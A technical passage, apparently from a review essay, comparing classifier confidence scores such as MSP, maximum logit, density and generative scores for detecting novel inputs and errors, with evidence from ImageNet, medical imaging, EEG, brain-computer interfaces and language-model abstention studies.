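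In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy but improved novelty detection. Comparing networks trained with and without it could therefore show a negative correlation between accuracy and novelty detection, even if better ordinary training improved both.

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tested whether examples of other classes add anything to ordinary training. They split ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown groups in three ways, varying how similar the groups were. Negative classes serve as training examples of what to reject, while unknown classes appear only in the test. One of their training methods, the entropic open-set loss, works like outlier exposure, with the negative images as the outliers.

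This training improved almost all the scores computed afterwards, so training for ordinary classification alone was not enough to get the best from those scores. But most methods worked well only on new images of the negative classes and tended to do poorly on the unknown classes, especially in the harder tests. A benchmark that uses the same novel classes in training and testing would therefore make these methods look much better at detecting unanticipated classes than they are.

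## Why a strong classifier often suffices, and where it fails

Ordinary training does not reward a network for detecting inputs from classes it wasn't trained on. Yet a well-trained classifier matched specialised open-set methods, and better training improved novelty detection over much of the tested range. Calibration, arithmetic, weak features and the position of novel inputs between the known classes could each explain this. These explanations lead to different predictions about when an ordinary classifier will fail.

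### Calibration on known classes

Vaze and colleagues explain their result through calibration. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data, this would give a perfectly calibrated classifier. Vaze and colleagues assume that a classifier with fewer test errors is closer to this ideal, so its low confidence is a better sign of a mistake. If low confidence also indicates a new class, the better classifier should detect novel inputs better too.

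The last step doesn't follow from the others. The unlimited data in this argument all come from the known classes, and calibration restricts the classifier's confidence only on those inputs. A calibrated classifier's average MSP on known inputs equals its accuracy, so if accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, average MSP rises from 0.80 to 0.90. This helps separate known inputs from novel ones only if MSP doesn't also rise on novel inputs, and calibration doesn't prevent it from rising there.

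In the example with two normal classes, the classifier outputs the exact posteriors, so it is perfectly calibrated, but MSP's AUROC for uniform novel inputs is only about 20%. Halving the standard deviation of both classes raises the accuracy from 97.7% to 99.997%, and the new classifier is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is still about 20%.

Calibration can also change without affecting detection. With two classes, dividing all logits by the same positive number changes every confidence value but preserves their order. The argument therefore also needs the premise that novel inputs look ambiguous to the classifier.

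### How much of the gain is arithmetic

The AUROC identity implies that a more accurate classifier has a higher novelty AUROC if its score ranks correct answers above errors. Krumpl and colleagues measured the quantities in this identity for their 56 networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for three scores.

| Score | Correct against wrong | Correct against novel | Wrong against novel |
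|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

GRAM separates known from novel inputs equally well whether or not the classifier labels the known ones correctly, and it detects errors no better than chance. MSP is the best of the three in the first two columns, the comparisons that matter for SCOD. But with an accuracy of 76.2%, these averages imply a novelty AUROC of about 85% for MSP, 88% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 90% for GRAM. MSP comes last on this measure because it gives low ranks to known inputs that the classifier mislabels.

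If the last two columns stay fixed, 10 more points of accuracy add 2.3 points to MSP's novelty AUROC, 0.5 to that of the nearest-neighbour distance and almost nothing to GRAM's. The effect of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the score. For example, two detectors that LeVine and colleagues tested both let through about 16% of novel inputs when the known images were all correctly labelled, but when those images were all mislabelled, one let through 43% and the other 77%.

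The change in the share of correctly classified inputs cannot explain most of the differences in novelty detection between Krumpl and colleagues' networks. As accuracy increases, the AUROC for correct against novel inputs rises and then falls, and so does the AUROC for wrong against novel inputs. For a typical method, the two differ by about 10 points. In the comparison between strong adversarial training and the same procedure with unaltered images, accuracy rose by 21 points and novelty AUROC by about 18, but the larger share of correct inputs accounts for only about 2 of those 18 points. At high accuracies, novelty detection gets worse, although a larger share of correct inputs would by itself improve it.

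Its share is larger in the TinyImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues. They also report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), the area under a curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted with the right label against the share of novel inputs accepted. This area is the chance that a random known input is classified correctly and scores above a random novel one. Dividing it by the accuracy gives the AUROC for correctly classified against novel inputs, and the identity then gives the AUROC for misclassified against novel inputs. The results, in per cent, are approximate because the published figures are averages over five choices of known classes. All three networks use the maximum logit as the score.

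| Training | Accuracy | Correct against novel | Wrong against novel | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random cropping | 64.3 | 79 | 53 | 69.6 |
| 600 epochs, stronger augmentation | 82.5 | 85 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing added | 84.2 | 88 | 55 | 83.0 |

Novelty AUROC rose by 8.8 points from the first row to the second. About 5.9 of those points came from the fall in the number of errors, using the average gap between the two group values. Label smoothing added another 4.6 points, of which only about 0.6 came from higher accuracy. Fewer errors therefore explain roughly half of the total gain of 13.4 points. Most of the rest came from better separation of correct answers from novel inputs, which improves both novelty detection and SCOD. But label smoothing also moved errors up relative to novel inputs, from 46% to 55%. This raises novelty AUROC and fits the finding that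 label smoothing makes errors harder to detect.

On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly ahead in novelty AUROC. By the same calculation, though, the two methods are almost equal at separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 85% on the easy split and 80.5% on the hard one. ARPL leads only because it ranks the classifier's errors higher, so it has no advantage for a user who wants errors rejected.

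### Weak features and small logits

A network's internal representation of an input encodes how strongly the input shows the features that distinguish the known classes. Novel inputs may lack many of these features, which would make the representation small and the logits low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) call this the familiarity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a novel input gets a low score because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new.

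Vaze and colleagues credit Dhamija, Günther and Boult (*Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, 2018), among others, with observing that novel inputs tend to have smaller representations. Dhamija and colleagues also designed a training loss, Objectosphere, that uses example images from other classes to increase the difference in size between the representations of known and unknown inputs, making them easier to separate.

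Ordinary training produces some of this difference without such examples. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average size of its representations during training. The representations of known and novel images started at similar sizes, but those of known images grew much more.

The loss function helps to explain why. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of $mn$ logits, where $n$ is the size of the representation and $m$ depends on its direction. The loss is then

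$$\log\left(1+e^{-mn}\right).$$

If $m=0.5$, doubling the representation's size $n$ from 4 to 8 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If $m=-0.5$, so that the network favours the wrong class, the same change raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Training therefore enlarges the representations of easy images and shrinks those of hard ones. Vaze and colleagues expect the network to treat novel images like hard ones. They found that the size of the representation, without the class scores, was a surprisingly good novelty score.

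Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, show how weak features affect MSP. A logit depends on the size $n$ of the representation and on its angle to the direction that the last layer associates with the class. Let $s$ be the cosine of the smallest of these angles, so that it is near 1 for a familiar combination of features. If the directions of the $K$ classes have unit length and are spread evenly, and the representation is equally far from all the other classes, their approximation gives

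$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left(-n\left(s+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)}.$$

With ten classes, this gives:

| Features | $n$ | $s$ | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, familiar combination | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 9.0 |
| Weak, familiar combination | 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 3.6 |
| Strong, unfamiliar combination | 10 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| Weak, unfamiliar combination | 4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.2 |

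Weak features thus lower both scores, which helps explain why MSP detects novel inputs at all. The maximum logit has an advantage when the other classes have unequal logits. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives a known picture logits of 4, 3 and −7, and a novel one logits of 2, −1 and −1. The known picture has strong features of both cats and dogs, so its MSP is only 0.73. The novel picture has weak features, but its MSP is 0.91 because no other class has a logit close to the highest. MSP therefore ranks the novel picture as more familiar than the known one, whereas the maximum logit ranks them correctly.

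Classifiers often misclassify known pictures with two strong candidates, so the maximum logit's advantage may apply mainly to errors. The OSCR figures support this for the 100-epoch TinyImageNet network. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the AUROC for separating misclassified known inputs from novel ones from about 49% to 53%, but lowered the AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones from about 80% to 79%. The 0.7-point gain in novelty AUROC therefore came entirely from the errors. This is one network on one benchmark, and the difference for correct answers is small, but it shows that the maximum logit can improve novelty AUROC without better separating novel inputs from the correct answers a user would want to keep.

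A novel input can also have familiar features. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. One digit had a representation of size 2.8, a cosine of 0.06 and an MSP of 0.60. Another had a size of 5.8 and a cosine of 0.56, about the same as some of the clothing, and its MSP rounded to 1. Neither MSP nor the maximum logit could flag the second digit without also flagging some of the clothing.

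### Novel inputs between the known classes

The calibration argument is missing a premise, which would hold if novel inputs fell near the boundaries between known classes, where the two optimal rules can agree. The geometry of the classifier's last layer affects how often novel inputs fall there.

Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the class directions have equal lengths and are evenly spread. With three classes, the directions would be 120 degrees apart. The trained networks they examined came reasonably close to this, although related classes, such as breeds of dog, were closer together. An even spread leaves more room for novel inputs in the low-confidence regions.

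Suppose a novel class shares half its features with one known class and half with another, and the network represents it as the average of those two classes. With three evenly spread classes and typical representations of size 8, a clear member of a known class has logits of 8, −4 and −4, while the mixture has logits of 2, 2 and −4. The mixture's MSP is just below 0.5 and its maximum logit is a quarter of the known input's, so both scores detect it.

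Pearce and colleagues tested how the arrangement of class directions affects novelty detection by fixing the directions before training. The known inputs were three classes of handwritten digits, and the novel inputs were pictures of clothing. AUROC was 98.6% when the network learned the directions and 98.9% when they were fixed and evenly spread, but only 70 to 74% for three uneven arrangements. Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6% in every case, so networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in novelty detection. The uneven arrangements also had a much higher loss, so ordinary training tends to avoid them. The test used only one easy pair of datasets, and the gap might be smaller for harder classes.

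They also object to simple examples like the one with two normal classes. The novel input at 6 is a typical class-B input multiplied by three, and many networks become more confident when all their input values grow. Images have a maximum brightness, so most novel images are not known images with every pixel value multiplied. A one-dimensional input also gives a network no features to extract. This is a fair objection to using the example to predict how often photographs will cause failures, but not to its original purpose of showing that exact posteriors are not enough.

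To see which failures matter in practice, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as novel inputs. They compared the entropy of the softmax outputs with an estimate of the density of known inputs in the last layer. The average AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Known data | Entropy | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 99.5 |
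| Clothing | 88.7 | 98.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 |

Using density gains an average of 4.2 points by addressing two kinds of failure: novel inputs in regions of high confidence, and known inputs that are ambiguous. Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where the network gives known and novel inputs the same representation, and conclude that overlap is the larger problem. This holds on average and for the three sets of coloured photographs, but on digits and clothing most of the loss came from the first two kinds of failure.

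The overlap figure is an upper estimate because it includes any error in the density estimate. It also treats density as the ideal score, but the best score is the density ratio.

Pearce and colleagues found much less overlap in an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet, where entropy averaged 99.5% and density 100.0%. But this test also used different data: satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants. These look very different from one another, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

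### When a new class looks like a known one

Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, regard feature overlap as a basic defect of classifier-based detection. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur and ears, and it loses no accuracy by ignoring the differences between cats and dogs. If a cat and a dog have the same representation, no score computed from it can separate them.

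Li and colleagues argue that distance scores conflate novelty with unusual features, and that uncertainty scores conflate it with ambiguity. The dog experiment also shows that a classifier may discard the information needed to compute the density ratio, in which case later examples of the novel class would not make up for the loss.

Li and colleagues tested two cases in which uncertainty is a poor guide to novelty. In the first, the known images were all ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes, which networks are less certain about than other known images. The AUROC against a set of novel ImageNet classes was only about 60%. In the second, the novel inputs were striped textures. The networks were as confident about these as about known images, and all the uncertainty scores performed at about chance. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the threshold that accepts 95%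 of known inputs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

They then estimated how much information the representations contain by training a linear classifier on labelled examples from each pair of known and novel datasets and testing it on held-out ones. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on the harder sets, which shows that some novel images are hard to separate from known ones by simple methods, even with labelled examples of both. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch, and the Mahalanobis distance itself is not linear.

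In a second experiment, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to a well-chosen set of feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing the directions required examples of the novel data, and directions that helped with one novel dataset hurt with others. A detector can therefore fail even if the network has learned the relevant differences, because one cannot tell from the known data which differences will matter.

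### Why common remedies leave errors in place

Combining scores cannot recover information that is missing from both. Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on photographs of species or on the novel ImageNet classes. ViM did not consistently beat the single scores either. These results are compatible with the optimal rule for SCOD, which offers no guarantee for sums without a correctly scaled density ratio.

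Outlier exposure improved detection for most sets of new classes in a CIFAR-10 test, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on known classes under new conditions by over 10%. For a user who needs the classifier to work on noisy or altered images, this loss of accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

Adding an extra class for novel inputs had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

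Another approach measures how much different plausible versions of a classifier disagree. This disagreement comes from limited data, so it should shrink as the training set grows, although new classes remain just as possible. In an experiment with a last layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection did get worse with more known data and approached that of a single network. The argument is convincing for a linear layer, where enough data determine every weight. It is less clear for flexible networks, because many such networks could agree on all known inputs and still disagree elsewhere.

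Replacing the classifier with a model of the known inputs' density does not solve the problem either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, known and novel inputs follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. Scoring inputs by the exact density of known inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it rejects very negative values as well as large positive ones. Scoring them by the ratio of the two densities rejects only large values and gives about 92%. A very inaccurate density model, with its mean far below zero, ranks inputs almost exactly as the ratio does, so a more accurate density estimate can make novelty detection worse.

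Larger models and more data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle error above 5% on the novel ImageNet classes. The best ordinary detection score did worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues removed much of the difference by using novel examples to choose the directions for the Mahalanobis distance.

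### What defenders of classifier scores can reply

These failures show that classifier-based detection is not guaranteed to work, but neither is any alternative that uses only known data. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but their own experiments show how badly a detector can do when its examples of novel inputs are unrepresentative. Without good examples, a user has to choose between imperfect assumptions, and it is often reasonable to assume that novel inputs lack familiar features. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, entropy reached an average AUROC of 88% without any examples of novel inputs.

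How serious the overlap is also depends on the known classes. A network that only separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks needs few features of animals. One that also separates many breeds of dog and other mammals must represent finer differences, some of which may help it distinguish a new species. This argument is plausible, but the weak results on the hard ImageNet split, despite its 1,000 known classes, suggest that having many classes helps only to a limited extent.

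A defender can also argue that some of these failures may not matter to the user. If the aim is to prevent wrong answers, low confidence on a photograph of several objects may be a good reason to withhold a label. Counting this as a mistake makes sense for novelty detection but not always for SCOD. The same applies to one of Li and colleagues' language tests, in which they trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another and treated sentence pairs from a second collection as novel. More than 95% of these pairs were accepted, but the second collection uses the same kinds of label, so many of the network's answers may have been right. This argument does not apply to confident errors, such as labelling a dog "cat".

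Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, which helps anyone who needs a working detector. But this improvement is weaker evidence that a network can detect classes it has never seen, because a network pretrained on internet images has almost certainly seen supposedly novel classes such as dogs.

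## Evidence from medical data and language models

Most of the experiments so far used photographs. Medical recordings and text are a useful check because their classes are often harder to tell apart, and because a model may still answer an unfamiliar input correctly. In most of the available tests, researchers ran trained models on recorded data, so the results show how well scores rank those examples, but not what happens when doctors or other users rely on a system.

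### Errors in medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared the softmax output with eight other confidence scores on images of colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None of the eight consistently beat the softmax output at separating correct answers from errors. The result held for two other network designs, on which they tested six of the nine scores. Ensembles of networks classified more accurately than single networks but were not consistently better at separating their correct answers from their errors.

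The softmax output had an AUROC above 75% on every dataset, which is useful but far from safe. With the threshold set to keep 80% of correct answers, a high share of errors still passed on most datasets.

Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better novelty detection does not necessarily improve error detection. Their experiments directly support only the error detection half of this comparison, because they took the novelty detection results from earlier papers that used other data. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) is a later study of the same problem.

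Bernhardt and colleagues set the cut-off for a positive diagnosis on chest X-rays and retinal photographs to give a false-positive rate of 20%, so the classifier did not always pick the more probable class. Their baseline score is the softmax output for the class it picked, which can be lower than the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### Altered brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured novelty detection and error detection on the same two EEG datasets in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. TUAB covers more than 2,300 people whose recordings neurologists marked as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG covers 1,122 people diagnosed as normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

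Bomatter and Gouk created novel inputs by altering two-second segments of the test recordings to imitate technical mistakes, such as a wrong sampling rate or electrodes plugged into the wrong sockets. They compared scores from the diagnostic classifier with scores from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the recordings without using the diagnoses. The best generative score, SITN (Signal in the Noise), runs the model backwards to turn a recording into noise and checks whether the result resembles the random noise used in training. The table shows novelty AUROC on TUAB, in per cent.

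| Alteration | MSP | Energy | Log-likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 98.9 |
| Two channels swapped | 54.9 | 49.4 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 82.3 | 94.2 |
| Channels measured against each other | 75.2 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 99.6 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz weakened | 51.4 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 60.4 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 51.1 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 99.0 |

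MSP was close to chance in most tests, but using a generative model was not enough by itself. When the alteration removed high frequencies, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the model's estimated density) ranked altered and ordinary signals in almost exactly the wrong order. The model assigned higher density to smoother signals than to ordinary ones, and the highest density to completely flat segments, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs accepts these signals first.

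MSP was better than SITN at identifying diagnostic errors on unaltered recordings. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with MSP but dropped at the very highest values. Accuracy had little relation to SITN, except that it dropped among the 1% of segments that SITN ranked as most unusual.

Bomatter and Gouk therefore propose two checks, either of which can make the system abstain. For the first, they set the SITN threshold to reject about 1% of known recordings. For the second, they converted MSP into a calibrated probability and rejected any segment with less than a 60% chance of a correct diagnosis. Both settings require only known data. The results below, in per cent, are for TUAB alone and for an equal mixture of unaltered segments and copies with a doubled sampling rate.

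| Check | Unaltered: answered | Unaltered: accuracy | Mixture: answered | Mixture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| SITN | 98.5 | 80.8 | 49.5 | 80.7 |
| MSP | 88.1 | 83.8 | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| Both | 86.9 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 84.1 |

The figures imply that accuracy on the altered copies was about 54.5%, close to guessing between two classes. Yet MSP accepted about 90% of the altered copies, compared with 88% of the unaltered segments. SITN accepted fewer than 1% of the altered copies. In the mixture, accepted wrong answers made up 27% of all segments with MSP alone, 10% with SITN alone and 7% with both.

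The optimal combined rule adds the two kinds of evidence, but this procedure checks each separately. A segment that narrowly passes both checks therefore gets a diagnosis, even if the sum would have been high enough to reject it. The advantage of separate checks is that the user doesn't have to convert a novelty score to the scale of a density ratio.

The test of the two checks is favourable because SITN detects a doubled sampling rate almost perfectly, whereas it would miss many mildly filtered recordings. Altering a recording does not change the patient's diagnosis, so the classifier can still be right. On CAUEEG, SITN detected weakened high frequencies with an AUROC of 99.4%, but this change harmed accuracy less than doubling the sampling rate did. Rejecting all of those recordings would therefore discard more correct diagnoses.

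In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's imagined hand movements and tested it on that person and eight others. Only SITN clearly separated the new people from the first. Average MSP confidence was highest for two new people on whom the classifier was more accurate than on the person it was trained on, which is sensible for error detection. But it was third highest for someone on whom accuracy was below chance.

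### Accuracy and unfamiliar movements

None of the alterations added a new class. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, tested new classes in brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain signals into commands for a device. The device should do nothing if the user makes or imagines a movement it has not learned. For each participant, the researchers trained a network on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and treated the fourth as novel.

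The table gives results for three datasets. The first row is the average AUROC for telling the known classes apart, and the novelty figures are medians. The correlations are rank correlations between classification and novelty AUROC within each dataset. DDU scores an input by the estimated density of the model's internal representation of it.

| | BNCI2014 (9 people) | Schirrmeister2017 (12) | Stieger2021 (62) |
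|---|---|---|---|
| Classification AUROC, % | 83.7 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
| Novelty AUROC, softmax, % | 54.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| Novelty AUROC, dropout averaging, % | 59.7 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Correlation, softmax | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, dropout averaging | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, DDU | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

Within each dataset, better classification correlated with better novelty detection for five of the seven methods. The exceptions were DDU and DUQ, which measures the distance to a centre for each class. Both had a median novelty AUROC of about 50%, so they detected novelty roughly at chance, regardless of classification accuracy.

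Mulder and colleagues infer that novelty detection will improve as classification improves. This is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it, because they compare different people and different missing movements. One person's brain signals may be clearer than another's, which would make both tasks easier. Good classification also isn't enough to ensure good novelty detection. Classification was best on Schirrmeister2017, but the softmax score was barely better than chance at detecting the missing movement in that dataset.

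### Why output probability misleads on unfamiliar text

In language tasks, a model can often answer an unfamiliar input correctly. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are passages of text from Wikipedia articles. The model correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions and between 18% and 48% of the questions in each of five other collections.

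The model's confidence was the probability of its chosen answer, which corresponds to MSP. At a confidence of 0.6, the model answered correctly about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other collections. Nothing in its training made its probabilities match its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

This is a problem mainly when the two kinds of question are mixed. An unfamiliar question with a confidence just above 0.6 ranks ahead of a SQuAD question with a confidence just below 0.6, although the SQuAD answer is much more likely to be right. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or none did, output probability performed about as well as the method that Kamath and colleagues proposed to replace it.

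Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity, the usual confidence score for models that write whole sentences, can also be misleading. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds its own output, averaged over the words or word fragments, so low perplexity means high confidence. A model trained to summarise BBC articles sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. A stock sentence like this can have low perplexity because each word is easy to predict, even though it is useless as a summary.

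Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with human ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The correlation was 0.256 for summaries of BBC articles but only 0.068 for summaries of casual dialogues. Perplexity was also unreliable for detecting novel inputs, with an AUROC of 91% for Reddit stories but 42% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which had lower perplexity than the BBC articles.

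### Adding evidence of novelty

Kamath and colleagues trained a second classifier, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right, without adding an explicit novelty score. The calibrator used the five largest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one other collection, and the test set mixed equal parts of SQuAD and a third collection. They also trained an outlier detector on the same features and examples to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% accuracy.

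| Confidence score | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Output probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% |
| Best possible ranking | 74.9% |

The last calibrator and the outlier detector differ only in what they are trained to predict, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. The outlier detector does worse because the model answers many unfamiliar questions correctly. Even a perfect outlier detector would do worse than the calibrator. If it ranked every SQuAD question ahead of every other question but ordered each group at random, the model could answer only about 51% of questions at 80% accuracy.

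The calibrator's features still contain some evidence of novelty, because passage lengths differ between collections. The calibrator answered 51.7% of questions without passage length as a feature, and only 24.6% without the answer probabilities. But a longer passage also contains more possible answers, which makes an error more likely, so this test cannot separate the two effects.

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with a separate novelty score. They fitted one normal distribution to the model's internal representations of its training data and another to its representations of general web text. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the first distribution minus the distance to the second, both without the square root. Each distance equals the log density of its distribution, up to scale and constants, so the score estimates the log of a density ratio, with general web text standing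 in for novel inputs. When computed from the model's summaries, the score detected CNN and Daily Mail articles as novel with an AUROC of 96%.

The combined score is the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 80th for novelty gets a total of 110, and the system withholds the summaries with the highest totals. The table shows Kendall's correlation with quality, which was measured by human ratings for the summaries and by BLEURT, an automatic measure, for the English-to-French translations.

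| Score | Summaries: familiar | Summaries: all | Translations: familiar | Translations: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Novelty score | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Perplexity is much better than the novelty score on familiar inputs, but the sum of the two scores is best on the mixtures. Part of the novelty score's success on mixed summaries may come from telling the sources apart, because summaries of some sources are worse on average. This helps in deciding when to abstain, but it doesn't identify the bad summaries within one source.

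A model can translate novel inputs well. The legal texts came from outside the translation model's training collection, but their vocabulary overlapped heavily with it, and the model translated them well. The novelty score failed to detect them as novel, with an AUROC of 39%, but this failure helped the combined system keep good translations.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Novelty is harder to define for large language models because their training text covers so many subjects. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studies a related distinction between questions that a model answers wrongly and questions that have no proper answer. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each model, he trained simple classifiers on its output confidence and on its hidden state, the internal representation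 of the question before the model answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models, in per cent.

| Source of the score | Correct against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 64–84 | 54–67 |
| Hidden state | 59–88 | 97–99 |

Output confidence helps find wrong answers but is poor at finding unanswerable questions. The hidden-state results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 87%. The samples were also small, at most 150 questions of each kind per model.

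Wagner's second test uses real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. The sound and unsound questions differ much less in wording than in the first test. Output confidence detected the false assumptions with an AUROC of 50 to 58%, compared with 59% for the words alone and 69 to 73% for the hidden state. Asking the models directly whether the assumption was sound gave an AUROC of at most 67%. When Wagner instructed a model to check assumptions before answering, it wrongly challenged 57% of the sound questions. Giving the instruction only when the hidden-state classifier flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

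He also limited the rate of answering unanswerable questions to 15% and the rate of wrong answers to 50%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, separate thresholds for the two scores met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers. A single threshold on output confidence kept 31%. A learned combination of the scores kept 81%, but it no longer showed which kind of failure had caused a rejection.

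These results support using separate scores for separate reasons to abstain, but an unanswerable question can still be familiar. For example, a model may have been trained on many discussions of a philosophical question that has no settled answer. In Wagner's closest test of unfamiliar input, the smallest model answered ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. Output confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%, because the model was less confident when the names were invented. The same score had failed on questions that sounded ordinary but had no proper answer.
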